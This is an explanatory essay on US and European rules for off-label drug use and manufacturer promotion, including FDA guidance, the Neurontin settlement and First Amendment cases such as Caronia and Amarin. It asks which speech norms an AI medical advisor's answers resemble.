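# Whether an AI medical advisor should follow the speech norms of drug manufacturers or of clinicians

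## What is an unapproved use of a drug, and who gives advice about it?

A use of an approved drug is unapproved if the drug's approved labeling does not cover the condition, patient group, dose or route of administration. Doctors and lawyers mostly call this off-label use. It is legal and common in the United States. Doctors may recommend and prescribe unapproved uses, but the company that makes the drug may not freely promote them. Patients can now also ask about these uses with general AI models, which are built for many purposes rather than specifically for medicine. A general model is neither a licensed clinician nor a drug manufacturer. Lawmakers did not have such models in mind when they wrote the rules for doctors and manufacturers, and it is an open question which rules the models' answers should follow.

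### Approval and labeling

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug for stated uses. Its authority comes from the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA), the main US statute on drugs and medical devices. The *New drugs* section of the U.S. Code bars anyone from introducing a new drug into interstate commerce without an approved application, which must contain full reports of the investigations into the drug's safety and effectiveness. Congress banned false or misleading labels in 1906, then added a requirement of safety in 1938 and one of effectiveness in 1962, according to *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for Congress.

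The test for effectiveness is "substantial evidence", which means adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical ones, from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug will have the effect its labeling claims (FDA notice, Federal Register, 2026). A single such trial can be enough if other evidence confirms it. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, a page for patients, explains that a "safe" drug is one whose benefits outweigh its risks for a particular use. Approval for one use therefore does not extend to another, because a side effect that is tolerable in a cancer treatment may be intolerable in a sleeping pill.

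When the FDA approves a drug, it also approves the drug's labeling. The core of the labeling is the prescribing information, a technical document for clinicians. The current regulation, eCFR's *Requirements on content and format of labeling*, requires this document to have seventeen numbered sections, including indications (the approved uses), dosage, contraindications, warnings, adverse reactions, clinical studies and advice for patients. The regulation also forbids implying a use that lacks substantial evidence of effectiveness. Legally, "labeling" also includes brochures and other written material that accompanies or explains the drug.

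Clinicians depart from the labeling in several ways. They may give a chemotherapy drug for a cancer it is not approved to treat, two tablets a day when the approved dose is one, or an oral solution in place of an approved capsule. They may also give a child a drug that its manufacturer tested only in adults, or continue for years a treatment that the manufacturer tested for eight weeks.

Clinicians often cannot tell whether a prescription is for an approved use. In a national survey reported by American Medical News (2009), physicians correctly identified whether the FDA had approved a drug for a given use only about half the time. For *Polypharmacy in Pediatric Palliative Care*, clinicians and pharmacists reviewed the same 951 drug treatments. The clinicians classified 18.4% as unapproved uses, and the pharmacists classified 32.9%. Part of the gap came from dosage, which accounted for 44.1%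 of the unapproved uses the pharmacists found and 18.3% of those the clinicians found.

Using an approved drug for an unapproved purpose is different from using a drug that the FDA has never approved for anything. The FDA approved ketamine as an anesthetic, so a clinic that infuses it for depression is using an approved drug for an unapproved purpose. Ketamine pamoate, which Alar Pharmaceuticals is developing for depression, is still investigational, so a doctor cannot write an ordinary prescription for it. In 2026, the FDA accused Alar of making misleading claims about the drug's safety and effectiveness, according to RAPS's *FDA issues untitled letter to Alar for false advertising of investigational drug*. The arguments about unapproved uses concern approved drugs such as ketamine, which pharmacies already stock and whose general risks are partly known.

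Labeling also lags behind medical practice, largely for commercial reasons. To add a use, a company normally files a supplemental application with evidence for it, but once generic versions are on the market, the company may have little to gain. The FDA approved trazodone for depression in 1981, for example, and doctors now prescribe it mostly for insomnia. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) reports that Americans spent nearly $195 million on the drug for insomnia in 2019, about ten times the $19 million that a trial for FDA approval typically costs. No manufacturer has much reason to pay for that trial, because a bad result would destroy existing sales and a good one might only attract more competitors.

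The FDA has tried to close such gaps itself. It has updated the labeling of three older cancer drugs, including capecitabine, and it recently approved leucovorin for a rare genetic disorder based on published literature that included case reports. In May 2026 it asked the public to propose other drugs that have compelling evidence for a new use but no company interested in applying. A use may therefore be missing from the labeling because the drug does not work for it, or simply because no one applied to add it.

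### How common unapproved prescribing is, and how well supported

The standard US figures come from Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford (2006), *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians*. They used a nationally representative survey from 2001 to match 160 common drugs with the diagnoses for which doctors reported using them, and classified each use as approved, unapproved with strong scientific support, or unapproved with limited or no support. Unapproved uses made up 21% of the total, an estimated 150 million drug mentions, and 73% of these unapproved uses had limited or no support. Some drugs were used mostly for unapproved purposes, including gabapentin, an anticonvulsant (83%), and amitriptyline, an old antidepressant (81%).

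The 73% figure depends on DRUGDEX, a commercial drug reference that Radley and colleagues used to judge support. They counted a use as unsupported if DRUGDEX's editors had recorded no good evidence for it, which is weaker than evidence that the drug fails. The figures for cancer medicine are quite different. Bodie cites a 2018 count by Shea and colleagues, who checked 43 cancer drugs against a compendium (a reference list of accepted uses) that Medicare relies on for coverage decisions. Of the 451 uses in the compendium, 56% were unapproved, and 91% of those carried one of its two highest grades of evidence. But a list of accepted uses will naturally show stronger support than a survey of what doctors actually do.

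More recent estimates of prevalence are higher, and they depend heavily on the definition. *Prevalence and relationship with health of off-label and contraindicated drug use* (Blankart and Lichtenberg, 2025) analyzed about 1.6 million outpatient prescriptions from 2016 to 2021. About 44% were unapproved when each drug's approved uses were compared with the specific condition linked to the prescription. The share fell to 25% when a prescription counted as approved if the patient had any condition on the drug's list. This looser test must miss some unapproved uses, such as when a patient with both depression and insomnia takes trazodone only to sleep. Neither test detects an unapproved dose or route, because both are based only on conditions.

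Doctors often prescribe drugs to children for unapproved uses, because manufacturers test many drugs only in adults. Researchers at Rutgers examined national surveys of office visits from 2006 to 2015 and found that doctors ordered at least one drug for an unapproved use in about 19% of children's visits. Among visits in which the doctor ordered any drug, the share with an unapproved use rose from 42% to 47% over the period.

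Whether unapproved use harms patients is harder to measure, because most records do not show why a doctor prescribed a drug. *Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale, Buckeridge, Verma and colleagues, 2016) used an electronic record system in Quebec in which doctors document the reason for each treatment. The study followed 46,021 adults who started 151,305 prescriptions between 2005 and 2009. Patients had 12.5 adverse drug events per 10,000 person-months on approved uses and 19.7 on unapproved ones. After statistical adjustment, the rate was 44% higher for unapproved uses. Almost all of the excess came from uses without strong scientific evidence, where the adjusted rate was 54% higher than for approved uses. Where the evidence was strong, the rate was 10% higher, with a confidence interval from 12% lower to 38% higher, so a moderate extra risk is possible even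 there.

These are associations. In *Off-label prescribing linked with higher rates of adverse drug events*, in The Pharmaceutical Journal, a commentator, Dreischulte, pointed out that patients who receive drugs for unapproved uses are likely to be more vulnerable, which may be why companies left them out of the original trials. But if frailty were the whole explanation, we would expect a clear excess of adverse events in well-supported unapproved uses too. The quality of the evidence for a use seems to predict harm better than whether the use is approved.

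### Standard care and serious harm

Prescribing certain antidepressants for nerve pain is an unapproved use that has become ordinary good practice. According to a review summarized by Medical Xpress (2012), the FDA has not approved some antidepressants for neuropathic pain, although doctors consider drugs of this class a first-line treatment for it. Amitriptyline is one such antidepressant. An advisor who mentioned only approved uses would not tell a patient with nerve pain about a treatment that many specialists would try first.

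The opposite case comes from cardiology. After a heart attack, patients with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die. In the 1980s, many physicians reasoned that suppressing those beats would save lives, and they prescribed encainide and flecainide to do so. The FDA had approved both drugs only for life-threatening arrhythmias, and the labeling noted the lack of information about patients who had just had a heart attack. The National Institutes of Health then ran a controlled trial. According to the FDA's *The Risks of Promoting Unapproved Uses*, the drugs markedly reduced the extra beats, but patients who took them had about 2.5 times the risk of death or cardiac arrest of patients on placebo. The theory was plausible, the profession had accepted it, and doctors could see fewer extra beats on the heart monitor. The FDA chose this example to defend its own rules, but it shows that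 wide acceptance among doctors is no substitute for a trial.

Many unapproved uses fall between these two, and trazodone for insomnia is typical. Kadiyala and colleagues estimate that at least 85% of the roughly 24 million US trazodone prescriptions in 2019 were for unapproved uses, mainly sleep. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises doctors not to use it for insomnia, but two systematic reviews concluded that it works.

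### Who speaks about unapproved uses

Several kinds of speaker might tell a patient or a doctor about trazodone and sleep. The manufacturer has a product to sell. According to the law firm McCarter & English, FDA guidance from January 2025 uses the word "firm" for those legally responsible for a product's labeling. A sales representative speaks to doctors on the manufacturer's behalf. The clinician examines the patient and prescribes under a state license. The pharmacist, also under state rules, dispenses the drug and may question the prescription. Publishers of compendia and journals print information on unapproved uses that FDA materials leave out, and Medicare consults some of those compendia when deciding what to pay for.

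General AI models are a new source of advice about unapproved uses. The developer is the company that trains the model and sets its general rules. The deployer is the organization that puts the model into a product and gives it instructions for that setting, such as a pharmacy chain that builds it into an app. The user is the person who asks it questions, and may be a patient, a carer or a clinician. One company can be both developer and deployer, as when it offers its own model to the public as a chatbot.

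Suppose a patient who sleeps badly asks a general model whether trazodone might help. The model replies that doctors often prescribe it for insomnia at low doses and that some patients report better sleep. A doctor may lawfully give a patient the same answer. If a manufacturer's sales representative gave it to a doctor, the government could use it as evidence of a new intended use, meaning the purpose that those responsible for a product intend it to serve. Because the labeling contains no directions for treating insomnia, the government could then charge the company with misbranding, the FDCA offense of distributing a drug with false, misleading or inadequate labeling. *FDA, Medical Communications, and Intended Use* (Klasmeier, 2023), which Klasmeier wrote as co-counsel to an industry group, adds that prosecutors may treat widespread unapproved use as a sign that the manufacturer has encouraged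 it.

A statement about an unapproved use of a drug is equally true whether a manufacturer or a clinician makes it, but the two have different reasons for making it. The FDA suggests that patients ask their clinician which studies support an unapproved use and whether it is likely to work better than an approved treatment. Patients can ask an AI medical advisor the same questions, and the wording of its answer doesn't determine whether it should follow the rules for manufacturers or those for clinicians.

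### Limits on speech and how courts test them

Any rule about what these speakers may say must satisfy the First Amendment, and courts first look at what the rule singles out. A content-based rule applies to speech because of its subject or message, as a ban on discussing unapproved uses would. A viewpoint-based rule is a content-based rule that takes sides within a subject, such as a law that lets people criticize an unapproved use but not praise it, and courts almost never uphold one. Other content-based rules ordinarily face strict scrutiny, under which the government must show that the rule is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and usually loses.

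Commercial speech, which proposes or promotes a sale, has less protection. The government may ban it if it is misleading or concerns something illegal. Otherwise courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the government to show that its rule directly advances a substantial interest and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The level of protection therefore depends largely on whether the speaker is selling something, but sellers are still protected. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), as Klasmeier recounts, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that burdened communications about drugs and held that the First Amendment covers speech in aid of pharmaceutical marketing.

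## Why may a manufacturer not promote a use that a doctor may prescribe?

The FDCA forbids companies to distribute a drug for a purpose the FDA has not approved. It does not explicitly ban off-label promotion, but prosecutors use what a company says about its drug as evidence of the purpose it intended. A doctor who recommends trazodone for sleep does not commit this offense, because the doctor does not put the drug on the market.

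### How a sales claim leads to an offense

The government starts by proving a new intended use. Under 21 CFR 201.128, which the FDA last amended in the Federal Register (2021), intended use means the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for a product's labeling, or of their representatives. Courts infer this intent from what a company said and did, whatever its executives say they meant. The evidence includes advertisements, labeling claims, a representative's spoken remarks, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it.

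During the 2021 rulemaking, some commenters asked the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused, because sellers could then avoid regulation by keeping quiet or lying. In the Federal Register, it listed cases where the seller had made no medical claim, such as people who sold balloons of nitrous oxide outside a rock concert and companies that labeled synthetic marijuana as incense, "not for human consumption".

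This broad definition worried makers of approved drugs, who often know that doctors prescribe their products for unapproved uses. Any company that sells trazodone, for example, can see that most of it is prescribed for sleep. The 2021 amendment therefore added that a firm is not regarded as intending an unapproved use "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that clinicians prescribe the drug for it, though that knowledge can still count alongside other evidence.

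Under the U.S. Code, a drug is misbranded unless its labeling bears adequate directions for use. The eCFR's *Drugs; adequate directions for use* defines these as directions that let a layperson use the drug safely for its intended purposes. Prescription drugs cannot meet that test, since patients need a clinician's supervision to take them safely. A separate regulation, 21 CFR 201.100, exempts them if their labeling instead gives practitioners adequate information, including indications, doses and side effects. Trazodone's labeling does this for depression but gives no dose or warnings for insomnia. If the government shows that a manufacturer also intends the drug for insomnia, the drug loses the exemption and becomes misbranded without any change to its label.

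The manufacturer cannot solve the problem by printing directions for insomnia, because the FDA must first approve that use. Prosecutors can also argue that a drug intended for an unapproved use is an unapproved new drug for that use.

FDA's *Communications From Firms to Health Care Providers Regarding Scientific Information* (2025) explains that the offense is introducing a product into interstate commerce for an unapproved use, even if the FDA has approved the same product for another use. A first violation is a misdemeanor even if no one meant to deceive, and a felony if prosecutors prove an intent to defraud or mislead.

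### The False Claims Act and the Neurontin case

Companies have often paid the largest sums under another statute, the False Claims Act, which makes a company liable if it knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the federal government or causes someone else to submit one. Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes, generally covers an outpatient drug only for uses that the FDA has approved or that certain compendia support. If a company persuades doctors to prescribe a drug for other uses, and pharmacies bill Medicaid for those prescriptions, the government can argue that the company caused false claims. This argument can apply even if the company's sales pitch was true, because the false claim is the pharmacy's bill.

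A company found liable owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. The act also lets private citizens sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the recovery, usually 15% to 30%. Employees with inside knowledge of a promotional campaign therefore have a strong reason to report it.

In 1996 David Franklin worked briefly as a medical liaison for Parke-Davis, a division of Warner-Lambert that sold gabapentin under the brand name Neurontin. The FDA had approved the drug only as an add-on treatment for partial seizures in epilepsy. According to the Justice Department, the company promoted it for bipolar disorder, pain, migraine, attention deficit disorder and other conditions. Its representatives raised these uses with doctors who had not asked about them, and it paid doctors to attend "consultants meetings" where they heard about these uses. It kept promoting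 the drug for bipolar disorder even though a controlled trial had found that placebo worked as well or better.

Warner-Lambert, by then part of Pfizer, settled in 2004 for $430 million. It pleaded guilty to violating the FDCA and paid a $240 million criminal fine. It also paid $152 million to settle the civil claims over federal and state Medicaid losses, and $38 million to the states for consumer protection. Franklin received about $24.6 million.

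The lawsuit also produced unusually direct evidence of how promotion affected doctors. Market researchers had asked doctors to fill in a form after a sales visit about gabapentin, and the litigation made the forms public. *Characteristics and Impact of Drug Detailing for Gabapentin* (Steinman et al., 2007) analyzed forms from 97 physicians who described 116 visits between 1995 and 1999. Most visits lasted five minutes or less. In 38% of them, the main message involved at least one unapproved use. After 46% of the visits, the doctor intended to prescribe or recommend gabapentin more often.

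The study recorded what doctors intended to prescribe, not what they prescribed, and it had no comparison group of doctors who had not been visited. Doctors were about as likely to plan to prescribe more after a visit about the approved use as after one about an unapproved use. This suggests that sales visits work in general, so a company allowed to talk about unapproved uses can expect more prescribing for them. A later case supports that reading. In 2010 a federal jury found that Pfizer's marketing of Neurontin had violated racketeering law and awarded the insurer Kaiser $47 million, which the law tripled. The appeals court upheld the verdict and accepted a health economist's statistical analysis linking promotional spending to prescriptions for unapproved uses.

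Radley and colleagues found that 83% of gabapentin use was unapproved in 2001, shortly after this campaign. Promotion probably explains only part of that figure. Doctors also had few good drugs for nerve pain, and in 2002 the FDA approved gabapentin for the nerve pain that can follow shingles. The company had promoted the drug for a kind of pain it turned out to help and for a psychiatric illness it did not, and a doctor listening to a five-minute pitch had little way to tell which use would work.

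### Reasons for restricting the seller

The FDA's main argument is that if a company could advertise a new use without approval, it would have much less reason to run a trial, which costs money and may fail, and the evidence would never exist. The FDA applies this argument even to the exceptions it allows, saying that companies would have less reason to develop evidence and submit it for review if they could use ordinary sales techniques for unapproved uses.

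The argument that the ban pushes manufacturers to run trials is strongest for a drug under patent, whose manufacturer would profit from a new approved use. It is weak for trazodone, because the ban has not led any manufacturer to seek approval for insomnia. It also doesn't justify silencing independent experts, since they don't apply for approval or profit from sales, and so their silence would not lead anyone to run a trial.

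A second reason is bias in research that manufacturers sponsor. The FDA cites two systematic reviews, covering 30 and 48 studies, which found that such research tends to favor the sponsor's product. A representative can therefore describe a published study accurately and still mislead a doctor, if the company sponsored the study and doesn't mention less favorable ones. In an independent review, people with no stake in sales assess the evidence, and the FDA can require data from trials the company would rather not discuss.

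The law also protects people who cannot check a claim for themselves. The Supreme Court wrote in 1943, in a passage the FDA quotes in the Federal Register, that modern industrial conditions leave people's lives and health "largely beyond self-protection". This describes patients. Doctors are better able to judge a study, but the FDA cites research showing that marketing techniques also change the attitudes and behavior of highly trained clinicians, regardless of the quality of the information. In one of those studies, opioid marketing to physicians was associated with their later opioid prescribing.

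The FDA says Congress required review before marketing because later enforcement comes after patients have suffered harm. It was responding to a commenter on the 2021 rule who suggested that regulators manage the risks of an unapproved use after a product is on sale. The same reason weighs against punishing companies only for false claims. Some of the harm is hard to see, because a patient who takes an ineffective drug may have no side effects and still lose the chance to take one that works. The FDA notes that this loss often cannot be fully remedied.

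It is also hard to know early on which claims are true. The agency points out that more than 95% of drugs fail during development, many of them after promising early results. The failure rate for new uses of drugs already on the market may well be lower, since their general safety is better known. But doctors wrongly believed that encainide and flecainide, two heart drugs already on the market, saved lives after a heart attack.

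The rule has a drawback, because the manufacturer often knows more about its drug than anyone else, and its complete silence would deprive doctors of useful facts. The FDA's draft policy *Responding to Unsolicited Requests for Off-Label Information* (2011) acknowledges that companies have "robust and current information" about their products and that an unapproved use may be the medically recognized standard of care. The FDA has addressed this problem through exceptions, and companies have also challenged the ban itself under the First Amendment.

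### What a company may send to clinicians

The 2025 guidance describes the main exception for information that a company volunteers. If a company follows the guidance, the FDA does not intend to treat the communication by itself as evidence of a new intended use. The guidance does not bind companies or the FDA, and a company that departs from it has not necessarily broken the law.

The guidance's term "firm" covers manufacturers, packers, distributors and licensees, and anyone communicating on their behalf. It therefore includes a doctor whom a manufacturer pays to give talks about its drug. It does not include an independent doctor, and it appears not to include an AI company with no tie to a manufacturer.

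The exception covers only communications to health care providers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, who prescribe or administer products to individual patients. The FDA justifies it on the grounds that clinicians must decide what to do next when a patient has tried every approved treatment or differs from the people in the original trials. Patients don't make that decision alone, and most could not assess a study's design from a reprint. The FDA expresses no view in the guidance on what companies may tell other audiences, so the guidance gives no assurance to a company that sends the same article to patients.

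The information must come from a published source. A company may share journal articles, clinical practice guidelines, textbooks or material from digital references such as UpToDate. Articles should be complete, unaltered and from a peer-reviewed journal with an independent publisher. Guidelines should rest on a rigorous review of the evidence and rate the strength of each recommendation.

The underlying studies must be "scientifically sound", a lower standard than the "substantial evidence" needed for approval. The FDA regards randomized, double-blind, controlled trials as the most rigorous, but well-designed observational studies, trials without a control group and meta-analyses may also qualify. A study with unreliable data does not qualify even if the company discloses every flaw, because disclosure would not make its results interpretable. Companies must also keep up with later research.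 The FDA gives the heart-drug trial as an example. Because of its results, a company could not now circulate an old article recommending those drugs after a heart attack.

With each publication, the FDA recommends that the company provide:

- a statement that the FDA has not approved the use and that its safety and effectiveness have not been established;
- the approved uses, the current labeling, and any warnings in it about the unapproved use;
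- contraindications, and any serious or life-threatening risks relevant to the unapproved use;
- the names of any authors or editors whom the company employed or paid;
- the study's methods, results and material limitations, if the publication omits them;
- the conclusions of other sound studies that conflict with it, with citations.

The last item would matter for a drug like trazodone, where the evidence for treating insomnia is disputed. A manufacturer that sent doctors a favorable study would also have to tell them about sound studies that found otherwise. If a company sends a whole textbook or guideline that covers many products, a general statement that some uses are unapproved can replace most product-specific disclosures.

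A company may also write its own summary, provided that it attaches the publication and identifies the summary as its own work. The FDA is stricter about these summaries because no independent editor has been involved. It excludes those that use celebrity endorsements, jingles, gifts or emotional appeals unrelated to the science, such as a sunrise or a basket of puppies. A company may invite doctors to "read now to learn more" about new data, but it may not tell them that a drug is "the best option for your difficult-to-treat patients". The FDA reasons that a company using such techniques is trying to persuade doctors to prescribe the drug, which is particularly clear evidence of the drug's intended use.

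The same concern explains why the FDA wants companies to keep this material apart from ordinary advertising. They should put it on a separate web page, with no direct link from pages that promote approved uses, send it in separate emails, and present it in a separate part of their conference booths. Otherwise doctors may assume that the FDA has approved every use they see.

The FDA issued guidance on distributing journal articles in 2009 and proposed revisions in 2014 and 2023. In comments on the 2023 draft, drug and device makers asked for more flexibility, while at least one nonprofit group supported strict standards, according to *Commenters split on FDA's off-label communication guidance* (Schneider, 2024). The companies seem to have gained some ground, as the law firm McDermott titled its analysis of the final version *FDA Relaxes Critical Positions on Use of Scientific Information in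 Off-Label Communications* (2025).

### Answering questions the company did not prompt

Companies can also answer unsolicited questions about unapproved uses, which the FDA has accepted since at least 1982. Under the agency's 2011 draft, a request is unsolicited only if it comes from someone completely independent of the company who asks without prompting. If a sales representative mentions an unapproved use and invites a doctor to ask for more, the doctor's request is solicited, and the company's answer may count as evidence of a new intended use.

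Patients and carers can make unsolicited requests too, so this exception covers people whom the 2025 guidance does not. Suppose a patient, unprompted, emails a trazodone manufacturer to ask whether the drug helps with sleep. Under the FDA draft, the company may send a truthful, balanced reply to that patient alone. Medical or scientific staff should write the reply without input from sales or marketing. It should answer only the question asked and include evidence both for and against the use. The company should enclose the approved labeling, important safety information and a list of references, state prominently that the FDA has not approved the use, and keep a record of the exchange.

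A company should say less when the question is public. If someone asks on an internet forum whether trazodone can treat insomnia, the company may say that the use is unapproved, give contact details for its medical department and link to the labeling. It should give a full answer only in private, because other readers didn't ask and the post may stay online after the information is out of date. If someone asks only which drug works for insomnia, the company should not answer, because the question isn't about its product.

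The draft also covers company websites that give prepared responses when visitors choose a disease from a menu or type in search terms. The FDA would treat requests made through the menu as solicited if the responses include unapproved uses, and those made through the search tool as solicited if the responses go beyond the information requested. By that reasoning, a manufacturer's chatbot that volunteered unapproved uses would probably fall outside the exception, even though each conversation began with a patient's question.

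A company that answers in some other way loses the assurance that prosecutors will not use its answer against it, but it does not commit what the FDA calls a "per se violation" of the law.

### The position in 2026

Neither policy is formally in effect. The FDA still listed its 2011 text as a draft in February 2026. The 2025 guidance is final, but its disclosure recommendations involve collecting information, which the White House budget office must approve under the Paperwork Reduction Act. In March 2026, the FDA still described the guidance as "not for current implementation" pending that approval. Companies can read both documents as statements of how the agency thinks, but the documents give them less formal protection than the detail might suggest.

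The changes in 2026 have been in related areas. On October 20, FDA (2026) announced final guidance on how drug companies may develop, distribute and label apps for use alongside their prescription medicines. RAPS's *FDA updates manufacturer communications guidance to emphasize application to devices* reports that the agency has also revised its draft guidance on what companies may tell insurers and other payors, to reflect a provision of the 2023 appropriations act. Payors choose which drugs to cover for whole populations, so the FDA handles them separately from clinicians who treat individual patients.

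### The European rule

European law reaches a similar result more directly. Directive 2001/83/EC requires EU member states to prohibit advertising for medicines that lack a marketing authorization, and every part of an advertisement must comply with the medicine's summary of product characteristics, the European counterpart of US prescribing information. An advertisement for an unapproved use breaks that rule without proof of a new intended use. The United Kingdom keeps equivalent rules in its Human Medicines Regulations 2012. The EU and the UK also ban advertising prescription medicines to the public, even for approved uses, which US law allows. Like the FDA, the EU makes an exception for answering questions. The directive's advertising rules do not cover correspondence needed to answer a specific question about a particular medicine, as long as any accompanying material is not promotional.

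## How far does the First Amendment protect a manufacturer's truthful claims?

The First Amendment does not protect false or misleading claims about a drug, but courts have found it harder to decide how far it protects truthful ones. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the government may not prosecute a company's representative solely for truthfully promoting a lawful but unapproved use. In 2023 another appeals court upheld convictions in which truthful promotion was part of the evidence. The two decisions conflict if prosecutors are punishing what a company says, but not if they are only using it to prove what the company intended.

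### The Central Hudson test

Courts judge limits on commercial speech by a test from *Central Hudson* (1980), in which the Supreme Court struck down a ban on energy advertising. It is the usual form of intermediate scrutiny for this kind of speech. The Supreme Court's *Thompson v. Western States Medical Center* (2002) sets out its four steps:

1. The speech must concern lawful activity and must not be misleading. Otherwise the First Amendment does not protect it.
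2. The government must have a substantial interest in restricting the speech.
3. The restriction must directly advance that interest.
4. The restriction must not be more extensive than necessary.

Suppose a sales representative tells a doctor that two systematic reviews found trazodone effective for insomnia. The statement is true, and doctors may lawfully prescribe the drug for that purpose. But the statement could still mislead if the representative left out the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's advice against using trazodone for insomnia. If the representative mentions both, the claim probably passes the first step. The government easily meets the second, since courts accept that it has a substantial interest in the approval process and in protecting patients from ineffective drugs.

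The last two steps are harder for the government. It would argue that a company free to advertise a new use has little reason to run a trial. The company would reply that doctors already prescribe trazodone for sleep, so silencing the company protects few patients, and that requiring a disclaimer would restrict less speech than a ban.

### The early cases

The Washington Legal Foundation, a public interest group, brought the first major challenge, whose history Judge Engelmayer (2015) recounts in *Amarin Pharma, Inc. et al v. United States Food & Drug Administration*. The group challenged FDA policies that restricted manufacturers from distributing textbook excerpts and journal reprints about unapproved uses. In *Washington Legal Foundation v. Friedman* (1998), the agency argued that this material proposed an illegal transaction and so failed the first step. The district court rejected this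 argument. It accepted that the policies encouraged companies to apply for approval of new uses, but found that they restricted more speech than necessary and ordered the FDA not to enforce them.

The court later struck down parts of a 1997 statute that allowed companies to distribute such material only under certain conditions. On appeal, the FDA read both the statute and its own policies much more narrowly, and the foundation agreed that this removed its general constitutional objection. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, dismissed the appeal and vacated the lower court's constitutional rulings. *Friedman* is therefore not binding precedent, although later judges still cite its reasoning.

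*Western States* concerned compounding, in which a pharmacist mixes or alters ingredients for an individual patient, such as someone allergic to an ingredient in the standard product. Congress had exempted compounded drugs from FDA approval on several conditions, including that pharmacies not advertise particular compounded drugs. The Supreme Court struck down the advertising ban by five votes to four.

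The government had used advertising to distinguish small-scale compounders, who cannot afford clinical trials, from large-scale manufacturers, who can. The Court assumed that the advertising ban helped draw this line but held that the government could have drawn it without restricting speech, for example by banning commercial-scale equipment or wholesale sales. The dissenters worried that advertisements would lead patients to seek drugs they did not need. The majority replied that the government may not suppress truthful information for fear that people will make bad decisions with it. The lawyers Kahan and Shapiro note that the Court instead suggested a label warning that the FDA had not tested the drug and that its risks were unknown.

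*Western States* helps drug manufacturers less than it might seem to. In that case, the government used advertising as a rough measure of a pharmacy's scale, which it could have limited directly. The ban on promoting unapproved uses is meant to make companies run trials, and a substitute for that ban is harder to find.

In *Sorrell* (2011), the Supreme Court considered a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using records of individual doctors' prescriptions for marketing without the doctor's consent, though researchers could use the same records. As Judge Chin summarizes the decision in *United States v. Caronia*, the law disfavored speech with a particular content (marketing) by particular speakers (drug manufacturers). The Court therefore applied "heightened" scrutiny, but it did not decide whether that meant strict scrutiny, because the law failed even the *Central Hudson* test.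 A ban on promoting unapproved uses also singles out one kind of message from one kind of speaker. The Court decided *Sorrell* after Caronia's trial but before the ruling on his appeal, so the appeals judges could apply it.

### United States v. Caronia

Alfred Caronia sold Xyrem, a powerful central nervous system depressant, for Orphan Medical. The FDA had approved the drug for narcolepsy patients with cataplexy, a condition involving weak or paralyzed muscles, and required its most serious warning on the label. In October 2005 Caronia met Stephen Charno, a doctor who was secretly recording their conversation for the government. Caronia discussed using Xyrem for insomnia, fibromyalgia, restless legs, Parkinson's disease and other conditions. A week later he introduced Charno to Peter Gleason, a doctor whom Orphan paid to speak about the drug.

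Orphan and Gleason pleaded guilty to misbranding charges. A jury convicted Caronia of conspiring to introduce a misbranded drug into interstate commerce, a misdemeanor, and the judge sentenced him to a year of probation and 100 hours of community service. In 2012 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, vacated the conviction, with one judge dissenting.

The government told the appeals court that it had used Caronia's words only as evidence of Xyrem's intended use. The majority found that the trial record contradicted this. In their closing arguments, prosecutors had referred to his promotion of unapproved uses more than forty times and never called it evidence of intent. The trial judge had also told the jury that a manufacturer's representatives "are not permitted to promote" these uses. The majority concluded that the jury could have convicted Caronia for his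 speech alone.

The majority then applied *Central Hudson*. It found that prescribing Xyrem for unapproved uses was lawful, that promoting such uses is not inherently misleading, and that the government's interests were substantial. But it held that banning promotion did not directly advance those interests, because doctors could still prescribe the drug for those uses and other people could still recommend them. Chin wrote that the law allowed the treatment but blocked information that would help doctors decide whether to use it.

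The majority also thought the government had less restrictive options. It could help doctors recognize misleading claims, require disclaimers, or make companies list every intended use when first applying for approval. It could also cap prescriptions for unapproved uses or forbid especially worrying uses, as Congress has done with human growth hormone.

To avoid a constitutional problem, the court read the FDCA as not criminalizing truthful promotion of an approved drug for a lawful unapproved use. The holding covers only such drugs and uses. The court also assumed, without deciding, that prosecutors may use promotional speech as evidence of intended use.

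The majority's weakest point is its answer to the argument about incentives. The ban could push a company to run trials even if doctors remain free to prescribe. Some of the proposed alternatives are also drastic. A national cap on prescriptions would interfere with medical practice far more than a limit on advertising, and could prevent some patients from getting a treatment that works.

Judge Debra Livingston made both criticisms in her dissent (Second Circuit, 2012). She distinguished *Sorrell* because Vermont had not claimed its law would prevent false or misleading speech, whereas Congress created drug approval partly to protect people from such claims. She also questioned how reliable the sales pitch was. The majority treated the case as being about truthful promotion, but Caronia had called Xyrem "a very safe drug" and said it had no contraindications, despite a warning that it could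 cause seizures, coma and death.

Livingston answered the objection that the ban applied only to manufacturers. She wrote that manufacturers are the companies the government needs to bring into the approval process, and that a ban covering more speakers would probably be broader than necessary. Even this strong defense of the ban therefore gives little support for applying it to people who do not make or sell the drug, such as independent doctors or the developer of a general AI model.

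### Amarin v. FDA

Caronia relied on the First Amendment after prosecutors charged him. Three years later, Amarin asked a court to protect its statements before it made them. The company sold Vascepa, an omega-3 drug that the FDA had approved for adults with very high levels of triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. It wanted to tell doctors about using the drug in patients on statins whose triglycerides were high but below that level.

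An FDA-approved trial had shown that Vascepa lowered triglycerides in these patients, and no one disputed the drug's safety. The FDA still refused to approve the use, because trials of other companies' drugs had left it unclear whether lowering triglycerides in such patients prevented heart disease. It then threatened Amarin with misbranding charges if the company promoted the use.

Amarin and four doctors sued the FDA in New York, where *Caronia* was binding. The FDA argued that *Caronia* depended on the particular way the government had tried that case. Judge Engelmayer disagreed and granted preliminary relief. According to FDLI's *U.S. v. Facteau* (2021), he held that truthful, non-misleading speech promoting an unapproved use "cannot be the act upon which an action for misbranding is based". *FDA Loses Battle to Limit Truthful, Non-Misleading Off-Label Promotion of Approved Drugs* (2015),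 by the law firm Crowell & Moring, called the decision the first known ruling to protect such promotion of a specific prescription drug.

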